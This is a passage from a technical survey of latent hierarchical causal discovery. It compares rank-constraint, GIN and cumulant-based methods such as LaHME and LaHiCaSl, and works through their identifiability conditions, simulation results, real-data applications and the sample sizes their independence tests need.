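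To show the limits of rank constraints, Xie and colleagues compare a graph with the arrow X3 → X4 to one without it. This comparison does not work if all four measures have a single latent parent, L, because a tetrad constraint already separates the graphs. Without the arrow, c12c34 would equal c13c24, but in the numerical example these products are 7 and 6. Covariances can therefore show that something besides L connects X3 and X4, but not which way an arrow between them points.

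### Hierarchies from rank constraints alone

*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* presents an algorithm that recovers much of a hierarchy from covariances. The algorithm tests the rank of the covariance block between a group of variables and all the others. If the rank k is less than the group's size, it gives the group k latent parents. It then replaces the group with these parents, as LaHME does, and resumes the search with k = 1.

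This search can group variables too early. In one of the paper's examples, X9, X10 and X11 each have a different latent parent, but the algorithm first places all three under the same two latent variables. This happens because it has not yet found other latent variables that belong in the correct clusters. A second phase corrects such errors by searching again among the children, siblings and grandparents of each latent set.

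A third phase looks for arrows within clusters. Suppose L1 causes L2 and L3, which both cause L4, and let every coefficient and noise variance be 1. To check whether L1 fully explains the dependence between L2 and L3, the algorithm puts a measure of L1 on each side. Each row and column below stands for one measure of the latent variable named:

| | L3 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
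| L4 | 3 | 2 |

The first two rows have rank 1, so there is no arrow between L2 and L3. Adding L4 as either a row or a column raises the rank to 2, so L4 must be a common effect of L2 and L3, and the algorithm can draw arrows from both into L4.

The algorithm recovers only the Markov equivalence class, so arrows that no common effect reveals may remain undirected, and even the top of a hierarchy can be uncertain. Suppose *g* affects verbal ability, reasoning, speed and memory, each measured by two tests. Reversing one arrow, so that verbal ability causes *g* and *g* causes the other three, gives a graph that produces the same covariances. Rank constraints can therefore show that a latent variable connects the four abilities, but not that it causes all of them. GIN can distinguish the two graphs, using a verbal score and a reasoning score as Y and the other verbal score as Z. The condition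 holds if verbal ability causes *g* and fails if *g* causes verbal ability.

Two other features are undetermined. When several latent variables form a set, the ranks may not determine which variable affects which child, so the algorithm connects every variable in the set to every child. It also merges some intermediate latent sets with their parents, because the ranks are the same with or without the intermediate sets.

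The identifiability theorem applies only to graphs that meet several conditions:

- Observed variables have no children.
- Each set of k latent variables has at least k + 1 pure children and another k + 1 neighbors.
- A set in the middle of a chain, or one that is a common cause of two other sets, has enough additional neighbors to put k on each side of a test.

A single latent variable therefore needs four neighbors. With only three broad abilities, *g* would have too few. This agrees with the Leiter-3 result.

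*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* lets observed variables cause other variables, including latent ones. However, its theorem excludes graphs in which a latent variable belongs to a triangle, such as the one formed by L1, L2 and L3 in the worked hierarchy. The method also recovers only the Markov equivalence class.

Rank constraints have the advantage of working with any noise distribution. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* compares its algorithm with the 2020 GIN algorithm on simulated data with Gaussian noise and with uniform noise. The table shows the average share of clusters of observed variables that each method recovered, first with 2,000 samples and then with 10,000. In the measurement models, every latent variable has observed children.

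| Graphs | Rank, Gaussian | Rank, uniform | GIN, Gaussian | GIN, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement models | 0.92, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.87, 1.00 |
| Trees | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.50 | 0.79, 0.95 |
| General hierarchies | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.52 |

The rank algorithm did almost equally well with both kinds of noise, while the GIN algorithm did much worse with Gaussian noise on the first two types of graph. The GIN algorithm's low scores on general hierarchies are less informative, since that 2020 algorithm was not designed for them.

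The clusters in the measurement models can be identified from the covariances even when the noise is Gaussian. The drop probably occurs because the program uses the closest available ω when no exact one exists. With Gaussian noise, the remaining dependence is only a weak correlation, which a general independence test can easily miss.

### Several latent parents at once

LaHME's 2024 successor, Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning (LaHiCaSl), can assign several latent parents to a cluster. Xie and colleagues demonstrate it on their graph with thirteen observed variables and nine latent ones:

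1. The first pass finds a single parent for {X5, X6}, another for {X7, X8} and a third for {X9, X10, X11}. No pair from {X1, X2, X3, X4} passes the GIN test, but every group of three does, so these four variables have two latent parents, L5 and L6.
2. The second pass places L5, L6, L7 and X12 under the two parents L2 and L3. It also places L9 and X13 under L4.
3. The third pass places L2, L3, L4 and L8 under L1.

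A direction test then shows that L4 causes L8, which completes the graph.

LaHiCaSl can also detect clusters that share only some of their parents. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 depend on both L1 and L2, while X4 and X5 depend only on L2. With Y = {X1, X2, X4} and Z = {X3, X5}, a weighted sum of the three variables in Y can cancel both latent variables, so GIN holds. If X4 and X5 had a separate parent L3 instead, the sum would also need to cancel L3, and GIN would fail.

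The rank algorithm requires each latent variable to belong to a set of p latent variables that has at least 2p + 1 neighbors, including 2p pure children. For p = 1, this is LaHME's condition. The rank algorithm is a closer alternative to LaHME than the tetrad methods are, because it also allows latent variables to have latent children.

| Method | Pure children for p latent variables | Total neighbors | Can the children be latent? |
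|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrad methods | 2p + 1 | 2p + 1 | no |
| Rank algorithm | p + 1 | 2p + 2 | yes |
| LaHiCaSl | 2p | 2p + 1 | yes |

LaHiCaSl requires one fewer neighbor per latent set than the rank algorithm, but it requires more pure children when the set has two or more variables. For a set of size p = 2, the rank algorithm requires six neighbors, including three pure children, while LaHiCaSl requires five, including four pure children. Each method handles some graphs that the other cannot.

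### Replacing GIN tests with rank tests

Estimating higher-order statistics takes more samples than estimating covariances, and independence tests become less accurate as Z grows. So in practice, LaHiCaSl searches for clusters with rank tests whenever Y has no more variables than Z. It uses GIN when Y is larger, as in the second pass of the worked hierarchy, where Y had two variables and Z had one. It also needs GIN to determine directions.

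Xie and colleagues state that the rank tests find the same clusters as GIN. This is true in the first pass of the worked hierarchy, where Z contains all the other observed variables, but it can fail in later passes. Suppose L1 causes L2, and L2 causes L3 and L4. Each has two measures, so all four latent variables are active after the first pass. If all coefficients and noise variances are 1, the block between {L1, L3} and {L2, L4} is

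| | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L3 | 2 | 2 |

The rank is 1, so the rank test accepts L1 and L3 as children of one latent variable, although L1 causes L3 through L2. GIN rejects the pair because the surrogate combination, 2L1 − L3 = L1 − ε2 − ε3, shares L1 and ε2 with L2. The rank is low because L2 blocks the treks from L1 on their Z side. The proof of equivalence misses this case because it covers only blocking on the Y side.

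### What LaHiCaSl leaves undetermined

Xie and colleagues proved that, with perfect tests, GIN recovers the latent sets, their children and the directions between sets in linear non-Gaussian hierarchies that satisfy the neighbor condition and rank faithfulness. An extension of the algorithm also recovers arrows between observed variables.

Rank faithfulness requires the children of a latent set to combine its members in different proportions. If X1 = aL1 + bL2 + e1 and X2 = 2aL1 + 2bL2 + e2, a single latent variable, aL1 + bL2, explains the dependence between X1 and X2 as well as L1 and L2 do.

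The order of the variables within a latent set also remains unknown. Suppose L5 causes L6, with L6 = cL5 + ε6, and each of their shared children has the form Xi = aiL5 + biL6 + ei. Substituting for L6 gives

Xi = (ai + cbi)L5 + biε6 + ei.

A model in which L5 and ε6 are unconnected latent variables therefore produces the same data. If L5 and L6 have no other children and no parents, non-Gaussian noise cannot reveal whether one causes the other.

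## Performance on data and the sample sizes the tests need

With a finite sample, the tests in LaHME and LaHiCaSl can miss a real dependence or falsely detect one. How often this happens depends on the sample size and how far the noise is from Gaussian.

### Running a GIN test

LaHiCaSl's test takes two sets of variables, Y and Z, and a significance level. Xie and colleagues run it in three steps:

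1. Estimate the covariances between Y and Z, solve ωᵀE[YZᵀ] = 0 for ω, and calculate ωᵀY for every sample.
2. For each variable in Z, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to get a p-value for the hypothesis that it is independent of ωᵀY.
3. Combine the p-values with Fisher's method. The pair passes unless the combined p-value is below the significance level.

HSIC uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two values are. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical values and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For n samples, HSIC builds two n × n tables of similarities, one for the values of ωᵀY and one for the values of the variable from Z. It then centers both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and averages the products. The average is close to zero if samples that are similar in one variable are no more similar than usual in the other. In the earlier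 example with X and e equal to 1 or −1, all samples with Y = 2 had the same residual, so they were similar in both tables even though Y and the residual were uncorrelated.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, worked out how large this average must be to count as significant. One method is to shuffle one of the variables many times, which destroys any dependence, and see how often the shuffled data give a larger average. Another approximates the average's distribution under independence with a gamma curve, which performed identically in their experiments with about a hundredth of the computation.

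In one of these experiments, which closely resembles a GIN test, Gretton and colleagues rotated two independent variables by an angle between 0 and 45 degrees, producing two uncorrelated but dependent mixtures. With up to 2,048 samples, HSIC generally detected the dependence at angles near 45 degrees but was unreliable at small angles, where each mixture consists mostly of one variable.

Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the p-values are independent and all the null hypotheses are true, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each variable in Z. But the p-values in a GIN test are not independent. In the extreme case of four identical p-values, a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject independence 14% of the time.

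Combining p-values can also hide a real dependence. If one variable in Z has a p-value of 0.001 and nine others have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.16, and the pair passes. Neither problem arises when Z has only one variable, because Fisher's method then returns the original p-value.

### LaHME in simulations

In 2022, Xie and colleagues tested LaHME on four graphs with six to thirteen observed variables, running it ten times on each graph at each sample size. The table shows the share of runs whose output contained any error, such as a missing latent variable or a reversed arrow.

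| Graph | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Case 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Case 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Case 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The 2020 GIN algorithm did almost as well on Case 1 but failed in every run on the other three graphs. BPC and FOFC, which are based on covariances, and CLRG and CLNJ, which reconstruct latent trees, failed in every run on all four graphs. This measure exaggerates the gap because these four algorithms do not determine directions. On Case 1 with 10,000 samples, BPC and FOFC found the correct number of latent variables, but every run still counted as a failure.

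LaHME did worse on larger graphs. With 10,000 samples, the share of graphs it got wrong was 0.00 for six observed variables, 0.10 for twelve and 0.40 for twenty-four. In the largest graph, 95% of the causal ordering was still correct.

Xie and colleagues also gave the observed variables Gaussian noise while keeping the latent noise non-Gaussian. In theory, this should not affect the result. With 10,000 samples, LaHME made no errors on Cases 1 and 3, but it failed in two of ten runs on Case 2 and three of ten on Case 4. Gaussian measurement noise brings the surrogate combinations closer to Gaussian, which probably makes dependence harder to detect.

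### LaHiCaSl in simulations

The 2024 simulations used eight graphs, with 50 runs for each graph and sample size. Cases 5 to 8 are hierarchies with eight to twelve observed variables. Xie and colleagues report these results for LaHiCaSl with 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples:

| Graph | Share of wrong graphs | Share of causal ordering correct |
|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 0.14, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.91, 1.00 |
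| Case 6 | 0.26, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.81, 0.92, 0.97 |
| Case 7 | 0.16, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 |
| Case 8 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.16 | 0.79, 0.88, 0.92 |

These rates are more precise than those from 2022 because they come from 50 runs. But the eight failures in Case 8 with 10,000 samples are still compatible with a true failure rate between about 8% and 29%.

The Triad algorithm, BPC, FOFC, CLRG and CLNJ failed in every run on these four graphs. They also got the number of latent variables badly wrong. In Case 8, their average error was between 6.3 and 8.0, compared with 0.22 for LaHiCaSl with 10,000 samples. The failures of BPC, FOFC and the Triad algorithm are unsurprising because these methods require every latent variable to have observed children. The comparison did not include the rank-constraint algorithm for hierarchies, which is LaHiCaSl's closest covariance-based competitor.

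The failure of CLRG and CLNJ on Case 7 is harder to explain, since that graph is a tree. Xie and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may have failed because they were designed for Gaussian and discrete variables. However, in a linear tree, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the path between them, whatever the noise distribution. Another possibility is that the heavy-tailed noise made the sample correlations inaccurate.

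In Cases 1 to 4, every latent variable has observed children. With 3,000 samples, LaHiCaSl missed 3% to 8% of the latent variables. Its largest advantage was in Case 4, where it missed 5% and the other algorithms missed 59% to 85%. In Case 3, which met the requirements of BPC and FOFC, the results were similar: LaHiCaSl missed 4%, FOFC 5% and BPC 8%. So these simulations do not show that non-Gaussian methods find latent variables better when covariances are sufficient.

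### How favorable the simulated noise was

In both sets of simulations, each noise term was the square of an exponential variable. The square of an exponential variable with mean 1 has a variance of 20 and a fourth central moment of 35,088, so its excess kurtosis is 35,088/20² − 3, or about 85. Changing the mean of the exponential does not affect the excess kurtosis. The noise in the 2020 simulations had an excess kurtosis of only about 2.8.

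Squared exponential noise is also strongly skewed, which makes dependence easier for an independence test to detect. As in 2020, the simulations included no weak effects. These conditions suit a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise, but LaHiCaSl returned a wrong graph in 44% of runs on Case 8 with 3,000 samples. None of these simulations shows how either algorithm performs when the latent noise is only slightly non-Gaussian.

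### Burnout, multitasking and mental ability

Xie and colleagues applied LaHiCaSl to three real datasets. The table shows the significance levels they used for LaHiCaSl and two of the algorithms they compared it with.

| Study | Samples | Observed variables | LaHiCaSl | BPC | FOFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher burnout | 599 | 32 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Multitasking | 202 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
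| Mental ability | 301 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

For the multitasking and mental ability data, the levels for BPC and FOFC were chosen to bring their outputs closer to the reference graph. This favored BPC and FOFC, but it would not be possible in a study without a reference graph. At a level of 0.001, both algorithms returned an empty graph for the multitasking data. LaHiCaSl's level varied by a factor of 1,000 across the three datasets and did not follow the sample size.

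The burnout data come from Byrne's study, and Xie and colleagues had also used them in 2020. Byrne's measures belong to eleven proposed factors. LaHiCaSl found ten latent variables, nine of which matched a factor exactly. The tenth combined decision making with superior support. BPC and FOFC each found six latent variables, partly because five of Byrne's factors have only two measures and these algorithms require three.

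This is a much closer match than in 2020, when only three clusters matched Byrne's factors. But the researchers gave LaHiCaSl helpful information, that each cluster had a single latent parent. This restriction rules out two of the 2020 clusters that did not match Byrne's factors, because they had two or three latent parents.

The causal order agreed with most of Byrne's conclusions. It placed role conflict, self-esteem and classroom climate before emotional exhaustion, and personal accomplishment last. But it placed external locus of control after emotional exhaustion, whereas Byrne had treated this personality trait as a possible cause of burnout.

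The multitasking data has 202 samples of nine measures. The reference model groups these measures under three factors for speed, errors and answers to questions, with a general multitasking factor above them. LaHiCaSl reproduced this model exactly, but LaHME had already done so with the same samples in 2022, so the later result is not independent confirmation. BPC found the three lower factors but not the general one, while CLRG and CLNJ found the general factor but missed speed.

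The mental ability data are scores on nine tests taken by American seventh- and eighth-graders. LaHiCaSl again matched the reference model, in which a general factor influences visual ability, verbal ability and speed. CLRG and CLNJ also found a general factor but added a latent variable that is not in the reference model.

All three reference graphs are hypotheses. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the true structure is usually unknown and use the published models as a baseline. In the multitasking and mental ability models, the general factor has exactly three children, so a good fit to the covariances is no evidence that this factor exists, as in the Leiter-3 example. LaHiCaSl's independence tests would provide such evidence if they were reliable with 202 or 301 samples.

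### How weak tests produce false structure

The null hypothesis of a GIN test is independence, and the algorithms interpret a failure to reject it as evidence of a cluster, a common parent or a causal direction. A weak test can therefore produce a false finding, whereas in many other applications, such as a drug trial with too few patients, it usually produces no finding. If the noise is nearly Gaussian or the sample is small, dependent pairs also pass the GIN test, and the algorithm reports structure that may not exist.

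In the smallest latent example, L1 causes L2. The test of the correct direction passes, and the test of the reverse should fail, but if the dependence is too weak to detect, both pass. A program that accepts the first direction to pass will then still report a direction, whichever it tried first, and one that compares the two p-values will choose a direction almost at random.

The upper levels of a hierarchy have the same problem. In the second pass of the worked hierarchy, only the independence tests could rule out the two wrong pairs. If the tests are weak, all three pairs pass, and the tests no longer show that L1 is the parent of the other two. The multitasking and mental ability graphs also have three latent variables in the second pass. Weak tests would accept all three pairs there whether or not a general factor existed, so those results are little evidence for one. The data support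 a separate general factor only if the later checks reject each of the three lower factors as the common parent.

The lowest-level clusters are less prone to wrong groupings, because their covariances can rule these out even if the noise is Gaussian. But with rank tests, too, the algorithm treats a failure to reject as a sign of structure. A small sample or a very strict significance level can make a block's rank appear lower than it is, which leads the algorithm to merge clusters wrongly. This may be why LaHiCaSl combined decision making and superior support in the burnout data.

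In 2025, Cai and colleagues found that LaHiCaSl made a similar error on data about industrialization and democracy in 75 countries. A standard model groups the six variables they selected into three clusters, but LaHiCaSl grouped them into two. The 2020 algorithm also failed to find the expected clusters. Cai and colleagues' own method, which uses higher-order cumulants, reproduced the standard model, but that model is also a hypothesis.

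Weak tests can also give the right answer by accident. LaHiCaSl, like the 2020 algorithm, did worse with larger samples on the graph with a single latent variable. It found the correct cluster in 59 of 100 runs with 1,000 samples, but in only 7 of 100 with 16,000.

Raising the significance level makes it easier to reject independence, which reduces false structure but also rejects more true clusters. Cai and colleagues tried levels from 0.01 to 0.3 with their method, which also uses HSIC, on samples of 50 to 400. Levels above the usual 0.05 tended to work better, but even the best setting recovered the full structure in only 19 of 100 runs with 400 samples and 6 of 100 with 50.

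### How many samples a direction test needs

The smallest latent example also gives a rough estimate of the required sample size. Let L2 = L1 + ε2, where L1 and ε2 have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, and let every measure have independent noise with variance 1. The test of the wrong direction compares X1 − X3/2 with X4. Their fourth-order joint cumulant, with each taken twice, is κ/2, as calculated earlier.

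To make this figure independent of the units, we divide it by the variances of the two variables. In noise terms, the surrogate combination is L1/2 − ε2/2 + e1 − e3/2, so its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.75. X4 is L1 + ε2 + e4, with variance 3. The standardized signal is therefore

(κ/2) / (1.75 × 3) = κ/10.5.

Let R be the combination and Z be X4, each rescaled to have variance 1. The sample estimate of the signal is approximately the average of (R² − 1)(Z² − 1). If R and Z are independent and Gaussian, R² − 1 and Z² − 1 each have variance 2, and their product has variance 4. The standard error of the average over n samples is then 2/√n.

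For the signal to equal three standard errors, κ/10.5 must equal 6/√n, which gives

n = (63/κ)² ≈ 4,000/κ².

With Laplace noise, which has κ = 3, the test needs about 440 samples. At κ = 0.1 the signal is 30 times weaker, so the test needs 900 times as many samples, or about 400,000.

The standard error of 2/√n is too small for heavy-tailed noise. The variance of R² − 1 is 2 plus the excess kurtosis of R, and the same is true of Z. The last column of the table corrects for this, assuming that all noise terms, including measurement noise, have the same excess kurtosis.

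| Noise | κ | Samples with a Gaussian standard error | Samples with the corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly Gaussian | 0.1 | 397,000 | 411,000 |
| Laplace | 3 | 440 | 1,050 |
| Squared exponential | 85 | less than 1 | 150 |

The correction more than doubles the required sample size for Laplace noise and shows that the simple formula fails for squared exponential noise. Even the corrected figure of 150 is unreliable, because a few extreme values can dominate the estimate in a sample of that size.

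Measurement noise also has a large effect. If its variance is 4 instead of 1, the signal falls from κ/10.5 to κ/66, and the required sample rises about fortyfold, to 157,000/κ². This matters most for the upper levels of a hierarchy, where the stand-ins are noisiest.

HSIC does not estimate this cumulant directly, so its sample size requirements will differ. A Gaussian kernel limits the influence of extreme values, which helps with heavy tails. But HSIC tests for every kind of dependence, so it will often need more data than a test designed for one kind. In the experiment by Gretton and colleagues, HSIC was unreliable when two variables were rotated by small angles. The signal in this example is as strong as that from a rotation of about 13 degrees in that experiment, for variables with the same excess kurtosis.

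If we apply the same example calculation to the three real studies, with a Gaussian standard error, the signal would just reach the significance level Xie and colleagues used if κ were about 3.8 for the burnout data, 4.9 for multitasking and 3.1 for mental ability. Even then, the test would miss the dependence in about half of all samples. Correcting for heavy tails would raise all three κ values. The real graphs have different coefficients and noise, but samples this small probably cannot determine a direction unless the latent noise is strongly non-Gaussian.

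Zhang, Filippi and colleagues (2016) note in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* that HSIC can detect any form of dependence given enough data, but its time and memory requirements grow at least with the square of the sample size. With 400,000 samples, each similarity table has 160 billion entries. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by running HSIC on a random subset of 2,000 samples whenever they had more. By the formula above, 2,000 samples are enough only if κ is at least about 1.4, however large the full dataset is.

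Faster approximations make larger samples practical. Zhang and colleagues replace the full similarity tables with a limited number of random features, so the computation grows only in proportion to the sample size. In their experiments, the fast methods performed about as well as existing tests while using much less time and memory. Activations for 400,000 tokens are easy to collect from a language model, so the computation the test requires may be a bigger obstacle than collecting the data.

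## Cumulants, mixing matrices and graphs that data cannot separate, 2021–2026

A GIN test takes its weights from the covariances and uses non-Gaussianity only to check the result. The joint distribution of the observed variables contains much more information than the test uses. Since 2021, researchers have studied how much of a latent graph the whole distribution determines, and whether methods can recover it without assuming pure children.

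### Direction in the mixing matrix

Overcomplete ICA estimates the *mixing matrix* A in X = AE up to the order and scale of its columns. Each column lists the total effects of one noise term on the observed variables.

As the canonical form showed earlier, zeros in the columns can reveal the direction between two latent variables. Suppose again that X1 and X2 measure L1, that X3 and X4 measure L2, and that every coefficient is 1. The latent noise terms then have these columns, with entries for X1 to X4:

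| Noise term | L1 → L2 | L2 → L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1's | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| L2's | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Each measure's own noise adds a column with a single non-zero entry. In the column for the effect's noise, the entries for the cause's measures are always zero, because that noise does not affect them. Reordering or rescaling the columns does not change this, so the causal direction is identifiable.

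The mixing matrix also shows which linear combinations of Y are independent of Z. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, ωᵀY is independent of Z exactly when ω cancels every column with a non-zero entry for some variable in Z.

### Combinations that covariances cannot find

When the covariances allow several solutions for ω, GIN holds only if all of them make ωᵀY independent of Z. Dai, Spirtes and Zhang (2022), in *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error*, instead used the dimension of the vector space of all ω for which ωᵀY is independent of Z. Their *transformed independent noise* (TIN) condition subtracts this dimension from the number of variables in Y. The result equals the rank of the block of A with rows for Y and columns for the noise terms that appear in Z.

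They applied TIN to a problem in which each latent variable has only one measure. Suppose four latent variables satisfy

- L1 = E1
- L2 = 2L1 + E2
- L3 = L1 + L2 + E3
- L4 = 2L1 + L2 + L3 + E4

and each measure Xi is Li plus its own noise. With one measure as Z and the other three as Y, GIN holds for X1 and fails for X2, X3 and X4. It therefore identifies L1 as the root but gives no order for the rest.

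When Z = {X2}, Y = {X1, X3, X4} and E1 to E4 have variance 1, the covariances of X1, X3 and X4 with X2 are 2, 7 and 16. Requiring a weighted sum of Y to have zero covariance with X2 gives one equation for three weights. One solution is 7X1 − 2X3, which shares E1 and E2 with X2, so GIN fails. Another is X4 − 2X3 − X1, whose latent part, E4 − E3, is independent of X2. TIN therefore equals 3 − 1 = 2. When Z is X3 or X4, no nonzero combination is independent of Z, so TIN equals 3 for both. The order is L1, then L2, then L3 and L4 together.

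Higher-order cumulants can identify the right combination. If E1 to E4 all have fourth cumulant κ, the joint cumulants of three copies of X2 with each of X1, X3 and X4 are 8κ, 25κ and 58κ, respectively. This gives a second equation, 8w1 + 25w3 + 58w4 = 0. This equation and the covariance equation together have only one solution up to scale, X4 − 2X3 − X1.

L3 and L4 remain tied because L4 affects no other latent variable. L4's noise term affects only X4, as does X4's measurement noise, so the data cannot separate the two noise terms.

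The method assumes a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, independent measurement errors, rank faithfulness and a measure for every latent common cause. It does not require pairs of pure children, but it cannot find a variable such as *g* that has no measure of its own.

Dai, Spirtes and Zhang tested four methods for estimating TIN on chains and fully connected graphs with three to ten latent variables and 5,000 samples. The two methods that solve equations like those above ranked first in 68 of 80 settings. A method that estimates the rank of a matrix of cumulants did worst, perhaps because outliers distort high-order cumulants. The latent noise had an excess kurtosis of roughly 1.7 to 3.6, so these tests provide little evidence about nearly Gaussian noise.

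On measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, the best score was TIN's 0.33, on a scale where 0 matches the accepted causal order and 1 is its exact reverse. The PC algorithm, which uses conditional independence, scored 0.49. Two unrelated orders would score about 0.5 on average, so TIN recovered some of the accepted order but far from all.

### Clusters whose members affect one another

If one measure affects another, tests based on Triad constraints or GIN can split a causal cluster into pieces and add a latent variable for each piece. In 2025, Cai and colleagues used cumulants to put the pieces back together. Two of their example graphs show how:

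- In the one-latent graph, L1 causes X1, X2 and X3.
- In the two-latent graph, L1 causes X1 and L2, and L2 causes X2 and X3.

In both graphs, X2 also causes X3. The method's first stage returns the clusters {X1} and {X2, X3} for both, which is wrong for the one-latent graph.

The second stage estimates the cumulant of the latent influence that X2 shares with each other variable. Suppose all coefficients are 1 and each latent noise term has fourth cumulant κ. In the one-latent graph, X2 shares L1 with both X1 and X3, so both estimates are κ and the algorithm merges the clusters. In the two-latent graph, X2 shares L1 with X1 but all of L2 with X3, so the estimates are κ and 2κ and the clusters stay separate.

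X2's own noise also reaches X3, so this pair gives two cumulants in an unknown order. The algorithm checks whether either matches, so it could mistakenly merge the clusters of the two-latent graph if X2's noise happened to have the same cumulant as L1.

The Triad constraint used two measures of L1 to find b, the effect of L1 on L2. With cumulants, one measure of L1 (X1) and one of L2 (X3) are enough. The joint cumulant of X3, X3, X1 and X1 is b²κ, and that of X3, X1, X1 and X1 is bκ, because noise specific to one variable does not contribute to a joint cumulant. Their ratio is b. The algorithm uses this ratio to remove L1's influence and find the next latent variable in the causal order. A final stage recovers the arrows between latent variables.

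The method allows arrows between measures in the same cluster, but not between measures in different clusters. Each observed variable must have exactly one latent parent, and each latent variable must have at least two children, at least one of them observed. The relevant higher-order cumulants must not be zero, and no effects may cancel. Estimating these cumulants takes a lot of data, as the method's small-sample results showed earlier.

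### Any number of latent common causes

When only two variables, X and Y, are observed, a GIN test has no third variable to use as a reference. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that cumulants can still reveal whether X causes Y, even if many independent latent variables affect both.

When there are no latent variables, their method uses a two-by-two matrix of third-order cumulants. Its top left entry is the third cumulant of X, its bottom right entry is the joint cumulant of X, Y and Y, and the other two are the joint cumulant of X, X and Y. Suppose Y = X + e, where X and e both have third cumulant 1. All four entries are then 1, and the rank is 1. Swapping X and Y gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which has rank 2. The rank equals the number of noise terms in the variable listed first,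 which is one for the cause X and two for the effect Y, since Y also contains the noise of X.

With m latent common causes, the matrix needs m + 2 rows and columns. If X causes Y, the rank is m + 1 with X listed first and m + 2 with Y first. The entries are cumulants of order 2m + 3, so two latent variables require seventh-order cumulants. This order is always odd, and symmetric distributions have zero odd cumulants above the first, so the method cannot work with Laplace or uniform noise, although both are non-Gaussian. The simulations used skewed noise, generated by taking the logarithm of the absolute value of each random number.

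In these simulations, with 5,000 to 50,000 samples and 100 datasets per setting, the method found the correct direction as follows:

| Latent common causes | Share of directions correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89–0.96 |
| 2 | 0.72–0.87 |

With two common causes, a method based on overcomplete ICA scored between 0.60 and 0.79.

In practice, the algorithm compares determinants instead of testing ranks. Chen, Peng and colleagues state that this comparison also works if the matrix is larger than necessary. But both matrices then have less than full rank, so both determinants are zero in theory and any difference between them comes from estimation error.

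The method finds arrows between observed variables, so it does not recover the upper levels of a hierarchy. It also assumes that latent variables act linearly. Tramontano, Drton and Etesami (2024), in *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models under General Confounding*, allowed latent variables to act in arbitrary non-linear ways and gave a graphical criterion that is necessary and sufficient for direct effects to be identifiable, apart from exceptional parameter values.

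### When two graphs are equivalent

*Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (Adams, Hansen and Zhang, 2021) takes a more general approach than these methods. It gives graphical conditions under which a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model with latent variables is uniquely identifiable. Dai, Albrecht and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this work did not establish which graphs fit the data equally well when the conditions fail.

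Dai, Albrecht and colleagues answered that question for linear non-Gaussian models with any arrangement of latent variables, including feedback loops. They call two graphs *distributionally equivalent* if both can produce the same set of distributions over the observed variables, so no amount of observational data can separate them. Graphs that are equivalent with non-Gaussian noise are also equivalent with Gaussian noise, but some graphs, such as L1 → L2 and L2 → L1, are equivalent only with Gaussian noise.

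Some equivalences are trivial. If a latent variable has only one child, its column in A is proportional to the child's, so ICA cannot separate their noise terms. A graph is *irreducible* if no equivalent graph has fewer variables. This is true exactly when every set of latent variables has at least two children outside the set. In an acyclic graph, it is enough for each latent variable to have at least two children.

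This requirement is much weaker than LaHME's condition of three neighbors and two pure children. The following graph meets it:

- L1 has the children L2 and L3.
- L2 has the children X1 and X2.
- L3 has the children X3 and X4.

L1 has only two neighbors, so LaHME's theorem does not cover this graph. In the intelligence example, L1 would be a general ability above just two broad abilities, each with two tests.

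### From paths to edges

Two irreducible graphs are equivalent if each can produce the other's mixing matrices, up to the order and scale of the columns. Dai and colleagues proved that comparing the ranks of blocks of the mixing matrix A is enough to check equivalence. Unless effects happen to cancel, the rank of a block equals its *path rank*, the largest number of directed paths that run from the column variables to the row variables without sharing any variable.

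In the example graph, every path from L1 or L2 to X1 or X2 passes through L2, so the path rank from {L1, L2} to {X1, X2} is 1. Path ranks are hard to work with because one new arrow can change many of them. Dai and colleagues therefore introduced *edge ranks* to causal discovery, drawing on older results in combinatorics. An edge rank is the largest number of sources that can each be matched to a different target, where a source can be matched only to itself or one of its children.

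Each path rank determines an edge rank between the complementary groups. Let the graph have n variables, and let p be the path rank from a group Y to a group Z. If r is the edge rank from the variables outside Z to those outside Y, then

min(|Y|, |Z|) − p = n − max(|Y|, |Z|) − r.

In the example, n is 7, both groups have two members, and p is 1, so r must be 4. A direct count also gives 4. The sources are L1, L2, L3, X3 and X4, and the targets are L3, X1, X2, X3 and X4. L2 can match X1 or X2, but the other four sources can match only L3, X3 and X4, which makes four matches in total.

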